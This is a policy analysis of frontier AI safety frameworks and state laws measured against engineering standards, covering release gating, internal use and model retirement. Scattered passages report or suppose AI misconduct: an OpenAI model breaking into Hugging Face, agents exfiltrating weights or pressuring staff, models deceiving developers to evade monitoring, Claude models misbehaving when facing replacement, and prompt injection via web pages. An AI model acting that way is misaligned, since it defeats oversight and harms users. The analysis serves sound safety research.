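Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps and programming interface from 23 October. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the publication of the weights on 5 November, China time.

In Europe and America it was still 4 November, the deadline Moonshot had set. During those twelve days, Moonshot could still study how people used the model, block abusive users, or change its plans.

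An interval like this is useful mainly if someone decides at the end of it whether to release the weights. But Moonshot promised them "by Nov 4" on the day of the launch, before any outsider could have tested the model. The interval was also short, with eight working days after the launch, while the Code describes at least 20 as appropriate for testing most risks.

Outsiders can test a hosted model before its weights are published, as the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart did with Kimi K3 in July. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, according to NIST. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, as promised.

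TechInformed reported that the institutes ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3. Outsiders also usually can't retrain a hosted model as they wish, so they can't test what someone could turn the model into once its weights are published. The developer has to either run that test itself, as Meta's framework requires, or give testers the weights before publishing them.

### Whether publication needs its own gate

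The main argument for a separate gate is that publishing weights is irreversible. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability weeks after a hosted release can block it the same day, but if the weights are public, the mistake matters until equally capable models are public anyway. Better tools may also make old weights more dangerous than they were when the developer tested them.

The usual reply is that the added risk depends on what attackers already have. Saxe argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that open models are only a few months behind closed ones, and that attackers can improve them by removing their safety training and teaching them to hack. Saxe thinks defenders gain more from wide access because they outnumber attackers and have more computing power, and wants US companies to publish weights more aggressively.

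On Moonshot's test, this reply works quite well for K3.1 Pro. DeepSeek's open model had already scored 85.7%, so an attacker looking for the best open hacking model had little reason to switch to one that scored 81%. At 90.5%, K3.1 Pro would have been the better choice. The removal therefore probably reduced the added risk by more than the 9.5-point drop suggests.

Moonshot's own comparison is less convincing. The company justified publication partly by arguing that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Other open models are a better baseline, because the companies that run closed models can refuse requests and ban users, so most attackers can't use those models' full abilities with the safeguards off.

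Comparing each model with the last one also allows risk to build up. K3 scored 33.3% and its successor 81% about three months later. If every developer may publish anything slightly better than what is already public, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports an analysis by the UK institute that found the gap between open and closed models had shrunk during 2026. If open models are only a few months behind, as Saxe argues, one with hacking abilities like those that led OpenAI to classify Astra as Critical could appear in 2027.

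A separate gate for publishing weights seems justified, and it can take into account what is already public. Someone would have to decide, after testing retrained versions of the model, whether publishing it adds an acceptable amount of risk in each area. K3.1 Pro might well have passed on hacking, but its hacking score doesn't measure the risk from biological weapons, which Moonshot would also have had to consider under such a gate.

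### Coverage of the ten stages

The levels below are for version 2 of Meta's framework. Its definition of deployment includes internal use, so the approval required before deployment should also apply to internal use. However, Meta notes that not every requirement applies to every kind of deployment. The levels for operation and modification describe Meta's duties, which don't extend to people who download the weights.

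| Stage | Coverage level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | assessed | Meta forecasts each frontier model's abilities and evaluates comparable models to anticipate its risks |
| Data preparation | absent | no duty to screen or remove training data |
| Pretraining | assessed; gated at critical | certain levels of performance trigger further tests; development of a critical model may continue only with validated safeguards |
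| Post-training | assessed; gated at critical | same rules as for pretraining |
| Testing | assessed | tests without safeguards set the risk level, and further tests check the safeguards |
| Internal deployment | gated | approval before deployment; regular assessments of the risks from internal use |
| External deployment | gated | approval before deployment, with extra fine-tuning tests before an open release |
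| Operation | assessed | Meta updates its safety report after a major incident or another change that alters its risk assessment |
| Modification | gated | a substantially modified model goes through the process again; smaller changes inherit the old risk level |
| Retirement | absent | no duty applies when Meta stops offering a model |

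## Planning, data and training compared with the standards

The company frameworks and the Code are weakest at the stages that IEC 61508 covers most thoroughly. The table gives their coverage levels for the four stages before testing. It shows both levels where coverage depends on how dangerous the developer has found the model to be.

| Document | Planning | Data preparation | Pretraining | Post-training |
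|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Code | mentioned | mentioned | gated | gated |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | mentioned | mentioned | mentioned | mentioned |
| OpenAI, both frameworks | mentioned | mentioned | mentioned; gated at Critical | mentioned; gated at Critical |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | mentioned | mentioned | mentioned; gated at a tracked or critical level | assessed; gated at a tracked or critical level |
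| Meta, version 2 | assessed | absent | assessed; gated at critical | assessed; gated at critical |

Only Meta requires an assessment at the planning or data stage, and no document sets a gate at either. Gates appear once training starts, but outside the Code they apply only to models that have reached a dangerous level of ability. This is a natural result of basing policies on capability thresholds, because capabilities can't be measured until a model exists.

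IEC 61508 has almost the opposite profile. On the same scale, its planning would be rated "gated", because someone has to verify the output of each phase before others rely on it. The other three stages would be rated "absent", because the standard doesn't cover training.

Where the level is low, a company may still do the work under another name or postpone it until the model exists. Work done under another name may need little more than better documentation, but postponed work can come too late to change the model.

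### Concept and scope

A frontier developer could carry out a concept and scope phase for a training run by writing down what it is trying to build, what the model will be able to access during training and who may use it. Developers already do some of this work. The AI Act makes them estimate the compute for a large run in advance, the Code requires a forecast of when more dangerous models will arrive, and Meta forecasts each frontier model's abilities. But none of these requires a decision on whether the run should start, so the concept and scope phase is absent.

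*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature on each step of risk management and lists the problems that remain open. It finds little guidance on where to draw the boundary around a model that other companies will fine-tune and build into their own products, and classes this as a conflict with traditional risk management. It classes the neglect of foreseeable misuse, however, as a failure to apply existing knowledge. It also observes that many company frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and pay less attention to how people will deploy it and which tools it can reach. A scope document would be the obvious place to describe the expected deployment and tools.

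### From hazards to safeguards

Threat modelling partly replaces hazard analysis. Meta writes scenarios in which a model contributes to a catastrophe, and xAI divides the process of designing a biological or chemical weapon with AI into five steps. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, observe that a "threat model" in this literature is roughly what safety engineers call a hazardous event. Companies therefore do this step under another name, but more narrowly, because they mostly start from a short list of known catastrophes. A hazard analysis is also meant to find dangers that nobody had thought of.

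Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that frontier companies don't describe any structured method of hazard analysis in detail. Mylius evaluated one such method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, and concluded that it can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. An analyst using it starts from the losses to prevent, maps who or what controls the system, and asks how each control action could go wrong, for example by being missing, unnecessary or badly timed. One control action in AI development is the order to stop a training run, so the analyst would have to ask what happens if it comes late. The analyst can ask this in advance, without knowing the model's abilities. At OpenAI in September 2026, two and a half hours passed between an alert and the stop.

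The next step in IEC 61508 is to turn each hazard into a precise safety requirement. Company frameworks more often require safeguards that are "adequate" or "sufficient". Feakins and colleagues count deriving such requirements among the biggest challenges for AI safety cases, because other industries derive theirs from established standards and regulations that frontier AI lacks. OpenAI now has one precise requirement, a time limit for cutting off a model's output, but it described it only after the incidents of summer 2026, so this step has come later than in IEC 61508.

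#### Sharing out the protection

IEC 61508 then divides the required protection between safeguards. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by staff at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, proposes a similar approach for AI. A developer first sets a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. It then pairs each measure of danger, such as a score on a hacking benchmark, with a minimum performance for its safeguards. Any two of the risk tolerance, the level of danger and the safeguard performance determine the third.

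As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 people a year seriously try to get help with a weapon from a model, and each one who gets it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Without safeguards, the developer should expect 0.1 catastrophes a year. If it will accept 0.001, it needs to reduce the risk by a factor of 100. Identity checks that stop nine people in ten reduce the risk by a factor of 10, so filters must stop nine in ten of the rest. If the next model makes each person it helps ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe, the filters must stop 99 in 100 of the rest.

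As with the reactor, this works only if the safeguards fail independently, but someone good at faking an identity may also be good at getting round filters.

Existing frameworks contain a cruder version of this allocation. Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each capability level, and OpenAI lists the kinds of safeguards a High or Critical model needs. Neither specifies how much of the risk each safeguard must remove. Calculating those amounts would start from guesses about how many people try to cause harm and how often they succeed, and Campos and colleagues concede that such links between capability and harm are hard to establish.

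A company also can't do this calculation without a number for the risk it will accept. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that frontier frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. US aviation rules limit catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Campos and colleagues think regulators should ideally set an equivalent limit for AI.

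#### Deciding in advance what counts as a pass

People planning a pressure cut-off decide how to validate it before anyone builds it. Frontier developers do this fairly well for dangerous capabilities. For example, Meta decided in advance what score on simple hacking challenges would mean that a model needs harder tests.

Developers do much less of this planning in advance for safeguards. OpenAI, for example, specified safeguards for Critical models only when it was already training one, so this part of validation planning has moved later.

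### How the frameworks score

SaferAI has turned its proposal into a scoring system. For *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, two researchers scored twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and two others reviewed the results. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best-scoring practice on every criterion would score 54%.

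The next table pairs steps from IEC 61508 with the criteria that come closest to them.

| Step in IEC 61508 | Closest criterion | Highest score | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis: known hazards | models how risks could lead to harm | Meta, 41% | xAI 31%, the rest 4% to 29% |
| Hazard analysis: unknown hazards | looks for new kinds of risk | 10% | nearly all 0% |
| Tolerable risk | defines the most risk it will accept | Meta, 22% | OpenAI 16%, xAI 13%, almost all others below 10% |
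| Safety requirements | sets measurable targets for safeguards against misuse | 10% | none higher |
| Allocation | shows that the safeguards paired with each threshold keep risk tolerable | Google DeepMind, 50% | half of the companies at 10% or below |
| Validation | shows that safeguards against misuse meet their targets | 25%, shared by six companies | lower |

Companies score higher on criteria that require only a qualitative description. OpenAI scores 75% for describing what its safeguards against misuse should achieve, but no company scores above 10% for setting a measurable target. Hardly any company commits to looking for unfamiliar risks, which supports the view that threat modelling covers only part of a hazard analysis.

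The ratings are a good guide to what companies have promised in writing. They are weaker evidence for SaferAI's approach, because SaferAI also wrote the framework behind the criteria. It also helped G42, which came third, write its framework. A low score doesn't show that a company's models are more dangerous. The criteria resemble some provisions of the Code, but the researchers leave a full mapping to later work, so a low score isn't evidence of a breach either.

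Some scores are also out of date. Anthropic was the only company to get 100% for the frequency of its evaluations, because version 2.2 of its policy used both a time interval and an amount of effective compute as triggers. Version 3 dropped the compute trigger. The assessment of Meta is based on its 2025 framework and predates an improvement. Version 2 of that framework gives an 80% refusal rate as an example of an adequate safeguard, which is the kind of measurable target that SaferAI found missing.

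### Data preparation and design

ISO/IEC 5338 and the NIST framework both cover data preparation. The frontier documents mostly treat training data as something to protect from theft or tampering. The Code's optional filtering and Anthropic's planned log searches come closer to checking the content, but no document requires a developer to assess, before training, what a model would learn from a dataset.

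In practice, developers now do this work during testing. They examine the finished model to find out what it learned from the data, then add refusals and filters. This order works poorly for abilities that are hard to remove, such as the hacking skills that Kimi K3.1 Pro inherited from its base model.

The standards' data rules are mainly about whether the data is clean, well documented and suitable for the task, so copying them wouldn't solve the problem. A collection of virology papers could pass every such check, and its quality would make it more dangerous. A frontier developer would also have to ask what harmful abilities a model could learn from the data, a question that neither standard spells out.

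Outsiders can't easily check this stage. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, compared the transparency of 39 models, 18 of them from companies that had signed the Code.

| Subject | Signatories' models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Use and deployment | 63.0% | 46.8% |
| Training and data | 45.1% | 51.2% |
| Compute and energy | 5.6% | 16.7% |

The signatories were more open than the other group about how to use their models and less open about how they made them. Signing the Code may not be the reason they disclosed less about development, because the other group probably contained more open-weight models, which come with more technical documentation. The benchmark measures transparency, not whether signatories carry out the Code's safety measures. Still, its results give no evidence that signing has made the early stages more visible to the public.

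The comparison is more mixed for design. Under ISO/IEC 5338, developers turn stakeholders' needs into requirements for the system, and frontier developers do something similar under another name. Ziosi and colleagues describe how these frontier developers write detailed specifications of a model's behaviour to guide the people who train and evaluate it.

Architecture gets less attention. Feakins and colleagues suggest that managers consider the possible harms of a new architecture before building it. Their example is one that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read. Developers would then lose much of the information that monitoring depends on, as Google did on a small scale in the training error it disclosed with Gemini 4 Argon. None of the five documents requires a developer to weigh this trade-off before training. A test before release might reveal the problem, but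 fixing it could mean retraining the model.

### Safety cases that start too late

Feakins and colleagues make a broader version of the same complaint about safety cases. They list thirteen documents on safety cases for frontier AI, including earlier versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, and compare this work with practice in industries such as aerospace and nuclear power, where a safety case begins with development and continues until decommissioning. For frontier AI, a safety case is usually an argument for deploying a finished model, based on tests in which the model showed no alarming behaviour. Feakins and colleagues point out that nobody would accept this for an aircraft, where the argument for safety includes the engineering decisions made throughout development as well as testing.

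They sketch an alternative for two hazardous events: a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. For each event, the developer would provide separate evidence from development, deployment and the period afterwards.

Even researchers who want earlier controls rely mainly on post-training in their discussion of weapons, which shows how hard early controls are to apply. They conclude that a developer can't remove all of the relevant material from the pretraining data because there is too much data. They then turn to reinforcement learning from human feedback, and to training the model to reason about safety rules before it answers.

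The paper is a conceptual critique with no experiment, so it can't show that a safety case covering the whole lifecycle would have prevented any particular accident. It also differs from earlier work partly in emphasis. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, use deployment as their main example but say that a safety case could also inform the decision to begin a training run. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, suggests safety cases before further development and before internal and external deployment, but leaves the exact milestones open. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal on documenting reinforcement learning runs is also a clear step towards what Feakins and colleagues want, although it doesn't cover pretraining.

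### Doing the work before the final training run

Campos and colleagues would start even earlier and finish most risk management before the final training run. This is partly because some safeguards, such as strong protection for the model weights, take a long time to build, and partly because commercial pressure is lower when the release date is far away.

During planning, the developer would study known risks, set its risk tolerance and decide which safeguards each level of capability requires. It would then use scaling laws, which predict performance from the amount of computation and data, to forecast which levels the model will reach. That would leave less to do during training, when staff would measure the model, check that the safeguards work and look for risks the plan had missed. Campos and colleagues give the example of a model that can read very long inputs. It might help with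 a biological weapon by using documents the user supplies, even if its training data contained little on the subject. A developer that had considered only what the model learned in training would have to revise its plan.

This proposal is based on practice in other industries and has not been tried at an AI company. The argument for preparing early is convincing, but "the final training run" is a less useful deadline than it seems. When Moonshot left the hacking material in, further training nearly tripled Kimi K3's score on its hacking test. A plan written before K3's pretraining could easily have missed most of that increase. The developer would need to repeat the planning before each large post-training run and adjust its forecasts for the new data and tasks.

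### Whether there is anything to analyse before training

Engineers can work out what would be dangerous in a reactor because they know its purpose, which chemicals go in and what the normal pressure is. The developer of a general-purpose model, which has no comparable function, can't list everything people will ask it to do and may not know what it can do until training is over, so one could conclude that a concept phase would have nothing to work on.

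Some established methods seem to depend on a defined function. In a hazard and operability study, analysts apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a process to find departures from the design. Ziosi and colleagues warn that such methods, which engineers developed for bounded and predictable systems, are hard to apply to frontier AI. They also question when a developer knows enough to set safety objectives. A developer that sets them too early may produce what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a document that exists to approve a decision already made.

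The objection is right about the finished model, because nobody can list all its hazards in advance and any probabilities attached to them would be very rough. It is much less convincing about the training run, which is an engineered process with a definite design. In many runs, for instance, the grader should see a model's answers but not its written reasoning. An analyst who applied "more" to what the grader sees would find the error that both Google and Anthropic disclosed in 2026. That is easy to say in hindsight, and a real study would also produce many possibilities that never matter. But the analyst could have asked whether the grader might see more than it should without knowing anything about the model's future abilities.

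A developer can also use a safety case to set the conditions under which a model is trained and used. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the scope of the safety case specifies the training compute, the training method, who can access the model and how the developer monitors its use. The case allows for a year of improvements in tools and prompting, and for additional training that uses roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. Beyond those limits, the developer has to write a new safety case.

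Much of this could be settled before training. For a run of 5×10^25 operations, an invented scope document might look like this:

| Subject | What the developer fixes | What reopens the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 5×10^25 operations in pretraining, at most 5×10^24 afterwards | going over either limit |
| Data | no collections of software exploits or advanced virology | a new data source or set of training tasks |
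| Tools | code execution on isolated computers, no internet | any new connection |
| Access | 40 named employees until testing ends | use by anyone else |
| Tests | hacking and biology tests after each quarter of pretraining and before each large reinforcement learning run | a score above the forecast range |
| Stopping conditions | pause if a score exceeds the forecast or monitoring fails for an hour | restart only with approval from outside the training team |

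None of these entries requires the developer to know what people will use the model for. They limit what can go wrong while the developer finds out what the model can do. The forecasts will sometimes be wrong, but IEC 61508 also allows for the first analysis being wrong.

Requiring a full scope document for every small run would waste a lot of time, mainly on experiments. Exempting small, well-isolated runs of weak models would avoid most of that. The exemption shouldn't depend on whether the company plans to release the model, because that would have exempted the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face.

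## Internal use, release, modification and retirement compared with the standards

Coverage improves once a model exists. All five documents require tests, and all except Anthropic's set conditions for release. The next table gives their levels for the remaining six stages. Where an entry has two levels, the second applies once a model has reached one of Google's tracked or critical capability levels.

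| Document | Testing | Internal deployment | External deployment | Operation | Modification | Retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Code | assessed | gated | gated | gated | gated | mentioned |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | assessed | assessed | assessed | assessed | assessed | absent |
| OpenAI, both frameworks | assessed | gated | gated | assessed | gated | absent |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | assessed | mentioned; gated | gated | mentioned; assessed | assessed; gated | absent |
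| Meta, version 2 | assessed | gated | gated | assessed | gated | absent |

All five documents address internal deployment in some way, whereas the three standards have no such stage. Some of the gates on internal deployment are weaker than they look. The Code sets no date for the decision, and OpenAI's gate, below the Critical level, covers only agents that substantially advance the frontier. The three standards do have a retirement stage, which the five documents don't address.

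### Testing in place

In IEC 61508, overall validation comes after installation. Frontier developers do most of their testing earlier, in a test environment, since a dangerous model could do harm as soon as people start using it. But these tests may not resemble real work. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model built for long tasks failed during a staff trial in ways that had not appeared in earlier tests.

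A staff trial is about the closest frontier AI gets to validation after installation. A reactor stands idle while technicians validate its cut-off, but a model that employees use for real work can already reach source code and internal messages. Internal deployment is therefore a source of danger as well as a useful test, so there is good reason to review a model before staff start using it.

### The argument for a separate internal stage

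METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) contrasts AI models with the products of other industries. A faulty car, toy or medicine mainly endangers the customer, so a crash test or clinical trial before sale is early enough. A powerful AI model can harm people who never use it, even before its release. Thieves might steal the weights, or employees might secretly misuse the model. An AI agent with unintended goals might sabotage research, copy its own weights out of the company or pressure people into helping it.

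METR compares this with research on dangerous pathogens, where strict security has to be in place long before anyone uses the results. It thinks developers should keep testing before release but should also, at a minimum, test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It also objects to secrecy, because a company that develops a dangerous model without announcing it exposes the public to a risk it doesn't know about.

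Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that the most advanced systems will be used inside the companies that build them before anyone else has them. If so, a safety check at release comes after the period when a model is furthest ahead of anything available to outsiders, including those who would have to defend against it.

One reply is that employees are few and known to the company. Google makes roughly this argument when it relies on background checks and limits on access. Suppose one person in a million would use a model to build a weapon. There would be 500 such people among 500 million customers, but only about a 0.5% chance of even one among 5,000 employees. Insiders can sometimes use a model without its filters, so each malicious insider poses a greater risk, but the argument is still fairly strong for deliberate misuse.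 It is much weaker for theft, and it doesn't address what a model might do without anyone asking.

Another reply is that a developer produces many checkpoints and experimental models, and fully reviewing each one would slow down all research, including safety research. METR's minimum allows for this by applying only to widespread use. But someone then has to decide what counts as widespread, and a model can do damage even if only a few people use it.

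The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face did so during an evaluation, before what OpenAI calls internal deployment, so a check before staff use would have come too late. METR had already noted that agents could misbehave even during training. The incident strengthens the argument for examining models before release, but it also means that a check before internal deployment can't replace controls on training and testing.

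### State laws on internal use

California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover internal use, though neither calls it deployment. The California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A company therefore doesn't have to publish the transparency report required with each deployment if the model stays inside the company.

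A large developer's framework must still describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". It must also cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. New York has since rewritten its law to match California's more closely, according to law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Enforcement of the New York law begins in January 2027. The table compares the California law with the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

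| Subject | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | more than 10^26 training operations, including later fine-tuning | same |
| Developers with the fullest duties | more than $500 million in yearly revenue | same |
| Framework | describes how the company "approaches" each subject | describes "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company specifies | every three months, or on another schedule that the state agrees to |
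| Report of a critical safety incident | within 15 days of discovering it | within 72 hours of establishing it or having good reason to believe it |
| Registration | none | required before a large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state |

Under New York's wording, the period for reporting an incident starts when a developer concludes that one has occurred, or when it has learned enough that it should have concluded so. This closes a loophole like the one in Anthropic's 30-day rule for internal models.

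In both states, a "critical safety incident" can involve an unreleased model. One kind occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would count only if it involved such deception or led to death, injury or enormous losses.

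The quarterly duty is also weaker than it sounds. The company sends a summary of "any assessment" of internal use, so if it carries out one assessment a year, it may have nothing new to summarise in the other three quarters. The summaries are exempt from both states' public records laws, so outsiders won't be able to check them.

New York's registration requirement is the only rule here that could in principle keep a company from operating a model internally, but the registration statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts and doesn't address safety.

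Neither law defines when internal use is too risky. On the coverage levels used here, both are rated "assessed" for internal deployment, since they require companies to have a way of assessing the risk and to follow it. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, and up to $3 million for each later violation. How much this achieves depends on the framework's wording, because a company that wrote that it "may" assess internal models can skip the assessment without violating its framework.

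### Amodei's waiting period

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Lifland (2026) quotes the details in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks each time they began to train it or deploy it internally, and the government could block either step. After training a model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait.

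The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps to build the next. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait "as an experiment" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Häggström thinks this is absurdly short, and compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when driving near a cliff in thick fog.

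Research continues during the wait because staff can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research 20% faster, 60 days with the old model achieve as much as 50 days with the new one, so the wait delays the company's research by 10 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the delay is 30 days. These delays add up over several generations of models.

Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) calculates the total delay with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In the model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, estimated that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The two sets of estimates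 are similar, but they don't confirm each other because both come from the same project's modelling. Both are far below the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in an earlier essay.

How a company uses a delay may matter more than the delay itself. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Lifland's modelling suggests that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. But according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei said the postponement had let Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

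A wait could also give testers time. A 60-day wait includes about 43 working days, roughly double the 20 that the Code describes as appropriate for testing most risks, but a 14-day wait includes only 10. Anthropic's promise doesn't require any tests during those 10 days or a decision at the end, so it wouldn't count as a gate. It also covers only research meant to improve future models, so staff could use the new model for other work from the first day, and most of the dangers METR described would remain. Amodei's proposed risk assessment before internal deployment would address those dangers more directly.

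### Who decides on a release

For harms as severe as those in the company frameworks, IEC 61508 would require a separate organisation to assess the model's safety.

In practice, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable, even under the Code, which normally calls for outside testers before a release.

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. The duty to have a framework also starts on 1 January 2028, according to the text from the Illinois General Assembly. California legislators dropped a requirement for audits starting in 2030 to address opposition to their bill, as an analysis by the California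 State Assembly records.

The Illinois auditors will check whether a developer complies with the law's framework requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An assessor under IEC 61508 has to judge whether the system is safe enough. A company could therefore pass the Illinois audit by faithfully following a weak framework. The audit is also yearly, so it might not examine a February release until December, while IEC 61508 requires an assessment before the hazards are present.

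An audit of this kind has the advantage of being easier to carry out. An assessor of the reactor can compare the cut-off's failure rate with a target, but frontier AI has few such targets. Lifland supports giving the government power to block models, but concedes that contested judgements are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. An independent assessor would face the same difficulty as the company's executives, but would not share their stake in a release.

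METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports are probably the closest equivalent to a functional safety assessment, because METR examined Anthropic's conclusions about risk, which a compliance audit might never consider. But the models were already in use by the time of the reviews. Amodei also wants every frontier company to have evaluators inside it with roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators could give an opinion earlier, but under his proposal the government, not the evaluators, would have the power to block a model.

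### Monitoring against an estimate

All three standards provide for monitoring after deployment, and the frontier documents mostly do too. ISO/IEC 5338 mainly addresses models that get worse as conditions change. For a frontier model, the greater worry is that users will find new ways to get dangerous help from it.

The operators' log in IEC 61508 would suit this problem because it shows whether the original risk estimates were realistic. Suppose an AI developer assumed that 1,000 people a year would seriously try to get help with a weapon, and its filters catch 400 in a month. At that rate there would be 4,800 a year, so the risk is nearly five times what the developer accepted, even if the filters work as well as planned. The frontier documents require or allow new assessments, but none of the five requires a developer to compare its monitoring results with such an estimate, and few developers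 have published one.

### A released model gains new tools

Suppose a company releases a chat model in March, then in September connects it to a web browser and a computer on which it can run programs. The model's weights haven't changed, but it can now act on what it reads, and instructions on a hostile web page could cause it to send a user's files to a stranger.

Under IEC 61508, engineers would first analyse the impact of the change and get it authorised. Because the browser creates a hazard that the original hazard analysis didn't include, they would return to that phase, phase 3. They would then write a new safety requirement, such as "no uploads without the user's approval", build the safeguard and validate the result.

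ISO/IEC 5338 would largely leave the company to decide whether to go back to design and development. The NIST framework calls for change management without specifying what it involves. The frontier documents differ more.

| Document | Do the new tools require a reassessment? |
|---|---|
| The Code | yes, before the change is available, if the tools materially undermine the reasons for accepting the risk |
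| Anthropic, version 3.4 | probably not straight away; the next Risk Report comes within six months |
| OpenAI, both frameworks | probably, as a major change in how people can use an existing model |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | only if Google believes the tools could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk |
| Meta, version 2 | only if adding tools counts as substantially modifying the model |
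| California and New York | a new transparency report if the company considers the model "substantially modified" |

Developers can reasonably reply that they have already dealt with the problem, since Google and Meta, for example, give models tools during testing. If the March tests included a browser and a code runner, the September change might add little, and a full reassessment would waste several weeks. This argument holds for tools that testers thought of and tried in a realistic setting.

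The main difference is that IEC 61508 requires an analysis of every modification, even if it takes an hour and finds no effect on safety, while most of the frontier documents call for one only if the developer already considers the change major or material. If the product team considers adding a browser a minor change, the safety team may never hear of it. Companies change their products too often to reassess a model each time, but a short written analysis would take little work, and an auditor could examine it.

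The frontier documents also give less guidance on where to restart after a change. A full assessment under the Code begins again with identifying risks, which suits the browser but would be excessive for a change that affects only one filter. For that change, IEC 61508 would let engineers return to a later phase.

### What happens to a withdrawn model

The standards treat retirement differently. ISO/IEC 5338 includes a disposal process with specific guidance on data, and the NIST framework calls for organisations to have procedures for decommissioning a system safely. Under IEC 61508, engineers check whether anything still depends on the system before they remove it.

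That check could matter for AI because a company might use an older, well-understood model to monitor a newer one. If it retires the older model to save money, it removes one of the newer model's safeguards. None of the five frontier documents specifically requires a developer to look for such dependencies. Only the Code has a rule that applies at retirement. It requires security to continue until the company deletes the weights or someone publishes them.

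In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic separately promises to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and from then on of every model in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. When it retires a model, it also interviews the model about its development and use, and keeps a report on the model's deployment. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

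Anthropic's reasons include users' wishes, the value of old models for research, the possibility that models have interests, and safety. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models behaved in misaligned ways when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. Anthropic hopes that making retirement less final will make such behaviour less likely, so how a company retires models could affect the safety of those still in use.

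thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called these steps more than anything seen at other AI companies. The frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta contain no promise either to keep a withdrawn model's weights or to delete them.

Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights could oblige the company to keep weights it cannot protect, a risk it doesn't discuss. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy provided for deleting weights in that case, but the current policy does not, and the preservation commitment makes no exception for it. The reports on retired models aren't required to assess the risk of keeping the weights.

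#### Whether the omission matters

METR points out that shutting down a company's service stops people from misusing the model through it, but the model's weights can still be stolen for as long as they exist.

The risk is probably small for most retired models. Companies usually withdraw a model because they have better ones, and a thief who got into their computers would take those instead. If open models are only a few months behind the frontier, a model that retires after two years is probably also weaker than a model anyone can download. Claude Opus 3 came out in early 2024, and stealing it would hardly help an attacker now.

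The risk is much greater for a model that a company withdraws early because it is dangerous. A regulator might order a recall, or a developer might abandon an experimental model after finding that it deceives its testers. Such a model could still be among the most capable in the world, but the reports and reviews that cover models in use would no longer cover it just when its weights most needed protection. The same applies to copies that developers train not to refuse requests so that they can be used in testing.

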